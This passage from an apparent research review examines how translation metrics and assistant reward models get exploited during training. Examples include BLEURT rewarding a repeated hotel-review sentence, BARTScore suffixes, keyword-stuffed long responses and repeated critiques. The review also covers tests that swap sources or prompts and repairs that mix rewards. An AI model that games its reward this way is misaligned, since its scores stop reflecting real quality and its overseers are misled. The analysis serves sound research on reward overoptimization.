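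BLEURT failed only on translation out of English, and did worst into German and Chinese. From German to English, training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by only 0.4%, lowered BLEU by 1.3% and raised COMET by 2.6%. BLEURT peaked after 5,750 steps from English to German but after only 100 from German to English, whereas COMET peaked after 300 to 800 steps in every direction. The long run was probably as much a result of the failure as a cause of it, since the score could keep rising only because the system had learned to produce text that BLEURT overrated.

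COMET and UniTE did not collapse, but when they were the reward, BLEU fell in every translation direction, by 15% to 39% for English to German. Yan and colleagues think the systems had moved towards translations with the right meaning but different words from the reference. They may be right, but they checked only with other metrics, not with human readers. They also found that metrics built on the same pretrained network, such as COMET and UniTE, tend to move together, so agreement between those two is weak evidence of quality. They acknowledge that their method can't detect a flaw that all the metrics share.

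### Why these sentences, and two repairs

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the translation system's own training data. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews, with sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable" repeated in slightly different forms. The system could therefore easily produce such sentences for any source, and they were likely to appear among its 12 candidates. BLEURT then scored them highly, and training reinforced them. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT overrated these sentences because its own training examples, many of them synthetic, came from similar text. They didn't test this explanation by retraining BLEURT on other data.

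Which of a scorer's flaws training exposes depends on the outputs the policy tends to produce. A system trained on parliamentary debates might never have produced a hotel review, and BLEURT would have looked safer than it was. For the same reason, COMET's better record shows only that these systems didn't find a universal translation for it.

Yan and colleagues attribute BARTScore's failure to its use of the probability that a text generator assigns to the text as a measure of quality, since repetitive text can be very probable without meaning anything. When they used only the probability of the reference given the translation, they instead got "universal suffixes", strings that the system could add to a correct translation without lowering its score. This is probably because the translation is the generator's input in this version, so extra text doesn't lower the score as long as the generator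 can still predict the reference.

They tried two repairs on the English-to-German system. One mixed minimum risk training with ordinary training on human translations:

L = λ L_MRT + (1 − λ) L_NLL

L_NLL is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the system gives each word of the human translation a high probability and very high when the system outputs a hotel review for every input. With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, the word-based metrics held steady and the learned ones rose. Stopping the BLEURT training before the collapse gave larger gains on the learned metrics, but BLEU and BERTScore fell.

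The other repair was to combine metrics. When the reward combined BLEURT and COMET, COMET and UniTE scores rose by about 14.5% and scores on word-based metrics held steady. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore also worked. The entropy returned to 11.55 in both cases, so the repeated sentences had disappeared. A text that exploits one metric's flaw usually gets a poor score from another, unless they share the flaw. Later researchers had people judge the output of such ensembles.

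Both repairs relied on human translations of the training sentences, either directly or through metrics that compare the model's output with them. Assistant developers can often mix in ordinary training on human-written text, but they don't have a trusted answer to every prompt.

### What a score depends on

BLEURT had a reference for every sentence, but the reference hardly affected its score for the hotel review. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) distinguishes "source access", which a metric has if the source is among its inputs, from "source grounding", which it has if its score depends on the source in the right way. The same distinction applies to references and prompts.

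A simple formula helps to separate the possibilities. For an input x, which may be a source, a reference or a prompt, and an output y, imagine the score as a sum of three parts:

s(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + m(x, y)

The term a(x) depends only on the input, b(y) only on the output, and m(x, y) on how well they match. When a developer picks the best of several outputs for one input, a(x) is the same for all of them, so the choice depends only on b and m. The same is true of minimum risk training and GRPO, which also compare outputs for one input. Suppose a correct translation gets 0.3 for b and 0.5 for m, while a hotel review gets 0.9 and 0. The review scores higher, 0.9 to 0.8, and will do so for every source sentence whose correct translation scores 0.8 or less.

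A metric can legitimately give fluent text a higher b(y), since fluent text is usually better than clumsy text. This becomes a problem when the policy can raise b without limit while letting m fall.

### Tests that withhold an input

Quality estimation (QE) models could do well on datasets from the annual QE competition without the source, or without the translation, as Sun, Guzmán and Specia showed in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* (2020). An ensemble of such models had dominated the competition in 2019. Sun and colleagues attributed this to the datasets, in which most translations had good scores and superficial features of the text correlated with the human labels. They concluded that QE models might be capturing how fluent the translation was and how complex the source was, and couldn't effectively model whether the translation preserved the source's meaning.

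*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a regular check on the annual ranking of metrics. It introduced "sentinel" metrics, which are trained on the usual human ratings but given only the source, only the reference or only the translation. None of them can measure whether a translation is accurate, so a sound ranking should put them near the bottom.

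*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) ranks three sentinel metrics among the competing metrics on four measures of agreement with human ratings of individual translations. The translation-only sentinel came 11th, 10th, 6th and 16th. The source-only sentinel came 25th on three measures and 13th on the other, and the reference-only sentinel did about equally badly.

A metric that never sees the translation can still outperform some other metrics, because some sentences are hard to translate and their translations tend to be worse. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) uses the source-only sentinel to predict which texts systems will translate badly, and found it the best of the learned methods for this task. In the formula above, the sentinel has learned a(x). Learning a(x) can inflate a metric's apparent agreement with human ratings, but it does no harm in training, because a(x)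 is the same for every translation of a sentence.

The translation-only sentinel has learned b(y), and its success is more worrying. It can rank two translations of the same sentence, and on one of the four measures it agrees with human raters better than many complete metrics do. This works because the rated translations came from real systems, where clumsy wording and wrong meaning tend to occur together. Training a policy on such a score can break that link, because the score rewards fluent text whether or not it is accurate.

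The sentinel results don't prove that the complete metrics work the same way. A metric might make good use of the source and still agree with raters no better than one that scores only fluency, if most of the rated errors can be detected from the translation's wording alone.

### Tests that swap an input

Gain and colleagues tested the complete metrics on 6,902 good translations in 14 directions, each with its source and reference. They scored each translation three times, first normally, then with the source replaced by another sentence in the same language, and finally with the right source and an unrelated reference. When the source is wrong, the translation still agrees with the reference but does not translate the source the metric was given. It remains a correct translation of its source when only the reference is replaced.

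| Metric | Correct inputs | Wrong source | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| XCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

A wrong source lowered COMET's score by 0.042 points, less than 5%, while a wrong reference lowered it by 0.435. The reference mattered more in 99.5% of the examples. This fits COMET's design, since Rei and colleagues had left out the source's own vector. With XCOMET-XXL, a later and larger metric also trained to detect errors, the score fell by about half with a wrong source and by 72% with a wrong reference.

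MetricX-24 responded most evenly to a wrong source and a wrong reference, but the balance depended on the translation direction. Into English, its score worsened by 8.1 points with a wrong source and 13.6 with a wrong reference. Out of English, the two effects were almost equal, at 10.8 and 10.7. Gain and colleagues suggest that MetricX may depend most on whichever input is in English, but they couldn't check this because every language pair they tested included English.

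They argue that the source should have authority over the reference, since a translation is good or bad in relation to its source. That definition is hard to dispute, but the test is a little unfair. When the translation and reference agree and the source doesn't, the most likely explanation is that someone attached the wrong source, so it is reasonable for a metric to mostly discount the source. The COMET result still matters for training, because it means the source adds very little to the reward beyond what the reference already supplies.

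General language models acting as judges have a similar tendency. Gain and colleagues cite experiments in which GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked translation systems with 89.1% accuracy when given the references and translations, and 87.6% when given the sources too. They think dropping the source for this reason would be a mistake, because it would adapt the evaluation to the judge's weakness. They propose, among other remedies, training metrics on examples with swapped sources and references. They add that reacting to the source isn't the same as understanding it. Liu and colleagues' verbatim copies of the source illustrate this, since they depend on the source completely.

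### Reward models with the wrong prompt

For reward models, the corresponding test is to change the prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) did this with six public reward models of about seven to eight billion parameters. They took responses from HelpSteer2, a collection of human-rated assistant responses, and scored each one under its own prompt and under four random prompts from the same collection.

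Pairing a response with a wrong prompt lowered its score by 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations, depending on the model. The true prompt scored higher than all four wrong ones for 88% to 99% of responses, compared with 20% by chance. The score still fell by 1.08 to 2.55 standard deviations when a language model wrote wrong prompts that were related to the original but asked for something else.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also split the scores into components much like those in the formula above. The largest component was the match between a response and its own prompt, which had 4 to 18 times the effect of the response itself. On ordinary responses, then, m(x, y) outweighs b(y), so a reward model of this kind shouldn't prefer an irrelevant response just because it is well written.

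Their other results make this less reassuring. Five of the six models expect a special marker at the end of the text. In four of them, removing it shrank the penalty for a wrong prompt by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations, even though the marker means nothing to a reader. Strong dependence on the prompt can evidently weaken when the text looks unlike the model's training data, and a policy being optimized tends to produce such text.

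The training method also affects how much a model penalizes a response paired with the wrong prompt. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained their own 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same response pairs, the penalty was about 2.8 standard deviations with regression on ratings and about 2.0 with the Bradley–Terry loss. A plausible reason is that both responses in a preference pair usually address the prompt, so relevance rarely decides which one is preferred, and the model learns little about relevance from the Bradley–Terry loss.

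*Poolwise* seems to conflict with *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), which tested reward models that grade step-by-step reasoning. The models still gave reasonable scores when given only the solution, without the question. Removing steps from the solution disrupted the scores more. The paper concludes that these models reward coherent and complete reasoning more than a correct understanding of the question.

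The difference between deleting the prompt and swapping it probably explains much of this. A solution to an algebra problem usually restates the equation, so a scorer can infer a missing question from the answer, but a swapped question contradicts the answer. A scorer may therefore detect a response about the wrong subject and still rank responses mostly by how they read. On reasoning tasks, a policy could then score well by solving an easier problem than the one it was set, as long as the solution is coherent.

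The sizes of the swap effects can't be compared exactly, because Gain and colleagues report them in each metric's own points and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report them in standard deviations. How often the score falls is easier to compare. A wrong source lowered COMET's score in 98% of cases and XCOMET-XXL's in 99%, so the two kinds of scorer look similar by this measure, although the reward models faced a harder test with four wrong prompts at once. There is no sign that translation metrics depend more on their sources than reward models do on their prompts. COMET, whose score fell by less than 5%, probably depends less on its source.

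### How much protection the source and reference give

A source text limits what counts as a correct translation, but it constrains the policy during training only as far as the score depends on it. Scores from some metrics, including COMET, depend on it very little. The failures in translation are therefore more relevant to assistants than the definition of the task suggests. This also weakens the concern that translation gives too optimistic a picture because its metrics can compare the output with a source.

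People and simple programs can still use the source to find errors. The hotel review could have been found without the source, or any knowledge of German, by counting repeated outputs. The same count would expose an assistant that gave one answer to a third of its prompts. The BLEURT case is too pessimistic as a forecast of complete collapse in assistant training, because the failure would be obvious and the reward models in *Poolwise* penalize irrelevant responses heavily.

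References seem to help, but the evidence is weak. Yan and colleagues saw no collapse when they gave references to the same version of UniTE that He and colleagues had used without them. A reference shows which language the user wanted, so it should discourage translations into the wrong one. But the two teams also used different systems and training methods, and on the languages that both tested, UniTE did little damage even without references. The choice of languages could explain the whole difference between their results. Adding the source to UniTE's input had no consistent effect. From English to German, BLEU fell further with the source than without it, but from German to English it fell less.

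BARTScore's universal suffixes show what could go wrong with an assistant better than the hotel review does. The translation before the suffix was correct, still matched the reference, and was different every time, so counting repeated outputs would miss the problem. An assistant could likewise answer each question properly and then add a paragraph of reassurance or caveats that raises the score whatever the prompt was. Swapping the prompts wouldn't reveal this, because the rest of the response would still depend on the prompt.

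## Reference answers as rewards in assistant training

An assistant can be rewarded according to how much of its reply's wording appears in a reference answer. Adding a paragraph of reassurance would then lower the score. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU, the word-matching translation metric, as this kind of reward. In short training runs, BLEU did about as well as a reward model with eight billion parameters.

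### Scoring a chat answer with BLEU

BLEU combines the share of matching phrases with a penalty for short output:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σₙ wₙ log pₙ), for n from 1 to 4

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. A sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in a reference, so extra repeats of a matching word don't raise pₙ. Each weight wₙ is 1/4, so the exponential is the fourth root of p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the output is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is exp(1 − r/c), where c and r are the lengths of the output and the reference.

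Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The table shows the scores for two answers of the same length. The scoring ignores capitalization.

| Answer | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 6/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0.56 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.76 |

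The wrong answer scores higher because it copies the reference's word order. A second reference, "Canberra is the capital of Australia", would raise the correct answer's score to 1 and leave the wrong answer's at 0.76, because BLEU counts a phrase as a match if it appears in any reference. The one-word reply "Canberra" would score very low with either reference, because its brevity penalty is exp(1 − 6), or about 0.007.

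*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that good answers to open-ended requests often score near zero against a single reference. It recommends BLEU only for tasks with several varied references and little variety in the output. Low scores matter less in GRPO training, which rescales the scores within each group of responses, so 0.02 and 0.01 give the same signal as 0.8 and 0.4. Better responses only need to score higher than worse ones in the same group most of the time.

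### Agreement with Chatbot Arena users

Chang and colleagues tested this on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' responses to the same prompt. They left out ties and very short or long texts, then had nine language models write references. This left 889 pairs with a reference from every model. For each pair, they checked whether the user had preferred the response with the higher score.

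| Way of choosing | Agreement with users (%) |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9 |
| Always the longer response | 65.1 |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5 |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72 |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2 |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7 |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6 |

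The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its results. The second is probably right, because it appears alongside the smaller model's result and puts the larger model slightly ahead, as the RewardBench leaderboard does. If so, BLEU trails the larger model by 3.4 points rather than 1.4. That is still close, since each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points.

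Picking the longer response agreed with users 65% of the time and BLEU agreed with them 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BLEU also favors longer responses, up to the length of the reference. But length doesn't fully explain BLEU's agreement with users, because neither the brevity penalty nor the phrase matching agreed well with them on its own.

Some of the rest comes from following instructions about format. One user asked for a verdict on some financial advice as a JSON object with two named fields. Both responses correctly called the advice fraudulent, but one was in JSON and the other in prose. The JSON response scored 8.7 out of 100 and the prose response scored 2.7, because the reference was also in JSON.

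The reference's length matters as much as the strength of the model that wrote it. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the responses, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between this difference in length and agreement with users. They suggest that when the texts differ greatly in length, unmatched phrases obscure the informative ones.

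In a larger sample of 18,219 pairs, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the many ways to write the same expression. The Canberra example suggests another cause, since a single wrong number can ruin a solution while changing only a few of its phrases.

### Training on 5,000 hard prompts

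BLEURT's agreement with human ratings did little to predict how it would behave as a reward, so the training runs matter more than the agreement study. Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from a public instruction-following dataset. Each prompt came with one reference answer. They kept the 5,000 prompts on which the untrained model's responses had the lowest BLEU, then trained the model on them for one pass with GRPO, sampling eight responses per prompt.

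The researchers compared BLEU rewards with rewards from the smaller reward model, random rewards, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the reference word for word. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results on four benchmarks of user requests. The table gives the averages, with a separate row for supervised fine-tuning that ran for as many steps as GRPO. The Llama model had already had some supervised fine-tuning because it could barely handle chat prompts without it.

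| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Developer's own assistant version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

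BLEU is clearly a real training signal, since random rewards improved Qwen2.5-7B by only one point and made the smaller Qwen worse. For Qwen2.5-7B, training with BLEU as the reward came within 1.3 points of training with the reward model and scored 4.6 points higher than one pass of supervised fine-tuning. For Llama, one pass of supervised fine-tuning worked best.

The longer supervised runs weaken the case for BLEU. With the same number of steps, supervised training on the references did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and equally well on Llama. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair because they learn so differently. Still, these results suggest that most of the benefit came from having good references and that turning them into a reward added little.

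Results with BLEU as the reward also depended on the choice of prompts. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts, the average score was 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones, and 33.4 with the easiest, which was slightly worse than no training. Training with the reward model worked equally well whether BLEU or the reward model had selected the hard prompts.

This helps explain a less favorable result in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026). They trained on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, with references from GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 31.6 on their five benchmarks when trained with BLEU, 36.3 with supervised fine-tuning and 37.3 with a newer reward model. Jiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, just as Chang and colleagues were promoting BLEU. But their setup is closer to what a developer would try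 first, and their result suggests that BLEU's near-tie with the reward model depended on selecting hard prompts.

### What people and a fact checker made of the responses

Two annotators compared 120 pairs of responses from the Qwen2.5-7B models trained with BLEU and with the reward model, without knowing which model wrote which response. One judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%.

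Chang and colleagues conclude that the two are equally good, but ties count in BLEU's favor in these figures. The second annotator preferred the reward model's response in the remaining 47.5% of cases, which may well be more often than they preferred BLEU's. Both annotators were co-authors, though they hadn't helped set up the study or seen any outputs before. They agreed only moderately with each other. The study rules out a severe failure like the hotel review, but it is too small to show that the two rewards are equal.

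The evidence on factual accuracy favors BLEU a little more. Chang and colleagues used VeriScore, a tool that extracts factual claims from a response and checks them against Google search results. Its score depends on the share of claims that the results support and on whether the response contains enough supported claims. On LongFact, a set of questions that need long answers, the model trained with BLEU scored 89.0, compared with 87.0 for the reward model and 81.6 for one pass of supervised fine-tuning. On history questions, BLEU scored 54.2, the reward model 50.5 and supervised fine-tuning 51.4. On FreshQA, which has shorter questions about current facts, BLEU and the reward model tied at about 60.6.

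A plausible reason is that BLEU can match names, dates and numbers but gives no credit for a confident tone alone. But VeriScore does not check whether a response answers the question. When asked for the age of the oldest living person, all three models named the same woman but each gave a different birth date, and VeriScore rejected all three dates. The BLEU-trained model added that she had lived through two world wars and the Great Depression. VeriScore extracted the claim about the Depression twice, accepting it once and rejecting it once.

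The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B also began 27% of its responses with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. The version trained with the reward model began 35% of its responses with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues doubt that this is reward hacking and think GRPO amplified a tendency already present in Qwen. BLEU could do little to stop it because it penalizes padding only in proportion to the padding's length, and one unmatched word in a response of several hundred barely changes the score.

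### Whose answers the model learns to match

People wrote 45.2% of the references in the pool of 50,000 prompts, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. To test the effect of removing human answers, Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 hardest prompts with references from one language model at a time. The average score was 42.9 with o4-mini's references, 42.4 with Claude's and 41.2 with DeepSeek-V3's, all below the 45.3 with the original mixture.

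References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest-ranked of these models on the leaderboard, gave by far the worst result, 34.6, which is about the same as no training. They averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512 during training, so it couldn't match the length of a typical Gemini reference.

Agreement with Chatbot Arena users was again a poor predictor of how well training worked. Across the five language models that wrote references, the correlation between this agreement and the trained model's score was only 0.34. Chang and colleagues call this moderately strong, but with five data points it is hardly evidence of any relationship. The average of BLEU and the reward model's score agreed with users better than either did alone, but training on it produced a model that scored 43.9, no better than training with either.

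The most serious obstacle to using this method at the frontier is that a company training the strongest model available has no stronger model to write its references. One result suggests that the obstacle isn't absolute. Trained with references from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.9 on benchmarks where that Llama model scores 40.1. However, Qwen's developers had reached 51.2 with the same base model, so the weak references probably brought out abilities it already had.

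### One reference for a question with many good answers

Correct translations of a sentence can differ in wording but have the same meaning, while two good answers to "Recommend a novel" may have nothing in common. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) adds that valid responses to an open-ended request may each satisfy different parts of it, so there may be no single best answer to use as the reference.

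Suppose that the people who write references recommend *Middlemarch* 30% of the time and each of 70 other novels 1% of the time. With one reference per prompt, *Middlemarch* matches with probability 0.30 and each other novel with probability 0.01, so a policy that maximizes its expected score will always recommend *Middlemarch*. Supervised fine-tuning on the same references would instead teach the policy to recommend it 30% of the time. With five independent references, the probabilities of matching at least one become 0.83 and 0.05. This reduces the ratio between them from 30 to about 17, but *Middlemarch* still has the highest expected score. A good reward model could give all 71 recommendations the same score.

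Chang and colleagues considered whether using BLEU as the reward harms creative work and found no sign that it does. On the creative tasks in one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 when trained with BLEU and 67.2 when trained with the reward model. But the judge was given only one response per prompt, so the test would not have detected a model that gave every user the same good answer.

Jiang and colleagues did measure variety, with a reward that allows more freedom of wording than BLEU. A language model first lists the key points of a reference and picks out keywords for each, which together make up about 15% of the text. The content score is the average, over the key points, of

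length of the longest common subsequence / max(keywords in the reference, keywords in the response)

The longest common subsequence is the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If the reference contains four keywords, a response that uses each once in that order scores 4/4, while one that repeats them until it contains 12 keywords scores 4/12. A second component uses short programs written for each reference to check the response's style, such as its length and formatting. The final reward is the average of the two scores.

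With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 39.8 on Jiang and colleagues' benchmarks, 2.5 points more than with the reward model. Its use also left responses about as varied, with a Self-BLEU (lower when responses differ more) of 24.0 across five responses to the same prompt, compared with 23.9 for the reward model, both measured on Qwen2.5-3B. So references needn't make a model repetitive, at least when there are three per prompt and they constrain 15% of the words. Using three references instead of one raised the 3B model's average only slightly, from 30.7 to 31.1. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, training with five references gave 44.2, slightly less than with the single original one.

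When Jiang and colleagues replaced the subsequence rule with the percentage of keywords present, the 3B model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8. The model had learned to write extremely long responses that mentioned as many keywords as possible.

### Letting a judge read the reference

A language model can compare a response with a reference by meaning instead of by matching phrases. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models as judges on five collections of human preferences. The judges agreed with people in 72.3% of cases with a standard prompt and no reference. Agreement rose to 79.1% when they had a reference from GPT-4o and detailed instructions on how to use it.

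Some of that gain came from the instructions. Shi and colleagues' own prompt without a reference reached 73.7%, so the reference and the guidance on using it added 5.4 points. Adding a GPT-4o reference to an older prompt that said little about how to use it reached only 74.0%. Weak judges gained the most, with Llama-3-8B rising from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B, already at 85.2%, gained less than a point. When the judges wrote their own references, average agreement was 73.3%, which suggests the benefit came mainly from the stronger model's knowledge. Judges as strong as GPT-4o also improved, but they used references that people had edited.

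Shi and colleagues then used the judges in training. They first fine-tuned two models on DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 prompts. Each model wrote five responses per prompt and judged all ten pairs, using DeepSeek-V3's answer as the reference. The best and worst responses became a training pair for DPO (direct preference optimization), which makes the preferred response more probable without a separate reward model. The table gives results for the model trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two benchmarks in which a GPT-4 model compares the trained model's responses with GPT-4's.

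| Scorer used to choose the pairs | Uses a reference | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning on references only) | – | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| ROUGE (word overlap) | Yes | 56.4 | 52.1 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 58.8 | 53.0 |
| The model itself as judge | No | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| The model itself as judge | Yes | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | No | 73.9 | 58.6 |

ROUGE, a close relative of BLEU, did worse than the judge that used no references, by 11 points on AlpacaEval. References help most when the scorer takes their meaning into account, though ArmoRM, a trained reward model, matched the best reference-based judge without using references. Results were similar for the second model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, except that the judge with references also beat ArmoRM, by 70.0 to 66.8 and 74.1 to 72.2.

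Reference quality mattered much more on AlpacaEval than on Arena-Hard. When GPT-4o-mini's answers replaced DeepSeek's as references, the AlpacaEval score fell from 73.1 to 44.4, but the Arena-Hard score fell only from 58.7 to 58.3. Much of the AlpacaEval drop came from the initial fine-tuning on weaker answers. References helped the Qwen model less on creative tasks than on coding and mathematics. Shi and colleagues suspect that references are harder to use well on open-ended tasks.

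A reward can also depend on whether a response is better than a reference. *Writing-RL* (2025) trains models to write long texts and rewards a response when a judge prefers it to a reference. BLEU can't reward a response for being better than the reference, because it gives its top score to a copy. But the references used in this method must be neither too weak nor too strong. When the model's own earlier texts served as references, it soon beat them easily and stopped improving, while the best available references were so hard to beat that early training became unstable.

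### Longer training

None of these experiments establishes what happens when a policy is optimized heavily against references. Chang and colleagues trained for only 1,250 steps, or 40,000 responses, and say they didn't explore training time. Shi and colleagues generated the policy's responses once, before DPO began, so the policy couldn't find flaws in the judge and exploit them again. Jiang and colleagues' reward curves rose steadily, but over only 10,000 prompts.

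One comparison in Chang and colleagues' results hints that training with BLEU as the reward may stop bringing gains early. With the 1,000 hardest prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 with BLEU and 44.1 with the reward model. With 5,000 prompts, it averaged 44.6 with BLEU and 45.9 with the reward model. These differences could easily be noise, and the extra prompts were also easier, and BLEU works poorly on easier prompts. The small drop in the BLEU average is consistent with a plateau, whereas a collapse would show a much larger drop.

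BLEU may fail less badly than a learned reward model because, on any training prompt, the highest possible score belongs to the reference or something almost identical to it. A policy that maximizes the score therefore ends up reproducing a decent answer, whereas the text a learned reward model scores highest may be nonsense. On new prompts, though, the policy has no access to the reference, so its best option is to write what references usually contain, at the usual length. That might mean safe, generic prose, but nobody has yet trained for long enough to find out.

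*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) offers the closest example of a long training run. It trained a language model to write critiques of responses before judging them, and part of the reward was the similarity between the model's critiques and human-written ones. At first this measured how many of the human points the model had covered, and the model learned to produce a huge number of critiques. The training reward rose while benchmark results got worse. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalized irrelevant points and trained for longer. Eventually the model began repeating identical critiques, and the similarity reward rose while the separate reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

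In one case, a model overoptimized against human-written references by repeating itself. The remedy was to add an instruction to the similarity judge's prompt to check for repetition. BLEU handles this automatically by limiting the credit for repeated phrases. Rubrics, which list criteria for a good answer, also give a judge something to compare a response with. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) both report that, with rubric-based training, quality peaks and then falls as training continues.

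A reward that uses reference answers can still be overoptimized. Translation results that depend on references overstate how well the same method would work for training the strongest assistants, because good references are hardest to get for them. The method works surprisingly well for a small assistant that can learn from a stronger model, although simply fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers may work just as well.

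## Expert error marks and pairwise preferences as training data

When nobody can supply good reference answers, a developer has to rely on people's judgments of the policy's outputs. Assistant developers usually ask people which of two responses is better. The most careful translation data come from professional translators who mark each error, and one might expect a scorer trained on these marks to be harder to exploit.

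### Marking errors with MQM

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard version of MQM for general translation. An annotator reads the source and the translation one segment at a time (usually a sentence), with the rest of the document in view. For each error, the annotator highlights the words and chooses a severity and a category, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar. Major errors may confuse or mislead the reader, minor errors are noticeable but don't change the meaning, and "neutral" is for personal preferences. The annotator marks up to five errors per segment, choosing the worst if there are more. If the translation is too garbled to mark individual errors, or is unrelated to the source, the annotator marks the whole segment as a single "non-translation" error.

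| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

Suppose the source is the German instruction "Nehmen Sie dreißig Tropfen täglich, außer am Sonntag." and the translation is "Take thirteen drops daily, except on sunday". "Dreißig" means thirty, so "thirteen" is a major mistranslation and adds 5 points. The small "s" in "sunday" is a minor spelling error and adds 1, and the missing full stop adds 0.1, so the first annotator's total is 6.1. If a second annotator overlooks the full stop and gives 6, and a third marks only the number and gives 5, the segment's score is the average of the three, 5.7. A perfect translation scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 25.

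Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5, which gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. They also dropped the "critical" severity, which the general MQM guidelines weight at 100, because what counts as critical depends on how people will use the text. A wrong dose of medicine therefore counts as much as five clumsy phrases. Anyone who disagrees with these weights can recompute the scores from the published error marks, which is impossible with a collection of preferences.

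Metrics such as COMET and MetricX do not use most of this detail because they are trained on the total score. A segment with one wrong number and a segment with five awkward phrases therefore have the same training target. XCOMET is an exception because it also learns to locate the errors.

### Expert and crowd rankings

Freitag and colleagues used the scheme on translations from the 2020 edition of WMT, the field's annual competition. For English to German and Chinese to English, they took ten translations of the same news texts, seven or eight by machines and the rest by people. Six professional translators marked the errors in each set, with three of them covering each segment. WMT's organizers had already collected ratings from 0 to 100. Freitag and colleagues added simple ratings from 0 to 6, some from crowd workers and some from a separate group of professionals, which helps separate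 the effect of expertise from that of marking errors.

The table gives the rank of six of the ten Chinese-to-English translations under each method.

| Translation | WMT ratings | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

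Human B came last of the nine translations that WMT rated. Under MQM it came second, with an average of 3.62 error points per segment compared with 5.03 for VolcTrans, the best machine system. The raters differed in expertise, but WMT's raters for this direction also compared each translation with a reference instead of the source. The crowd workers did have the source, but they barely distinguished between the ten translations, giving them averages between 4.83 and 5.11.

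The professionals who gave simple ratings ranked the systems almost the same way as the professionals who marked errors, so who rates seems to matter more for ranking systems than whether they mark errors. The two methods agreed much less about individual segments, with a correlation of about 0.5, and a scorer learns from individual segments.

One of the human translations in the English-to-German results was a paraphrase that linguists made by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. WMT's raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last of ten, and the crowd workers ranked it fifth. Both groups of professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favor literal translations that are easy to check.

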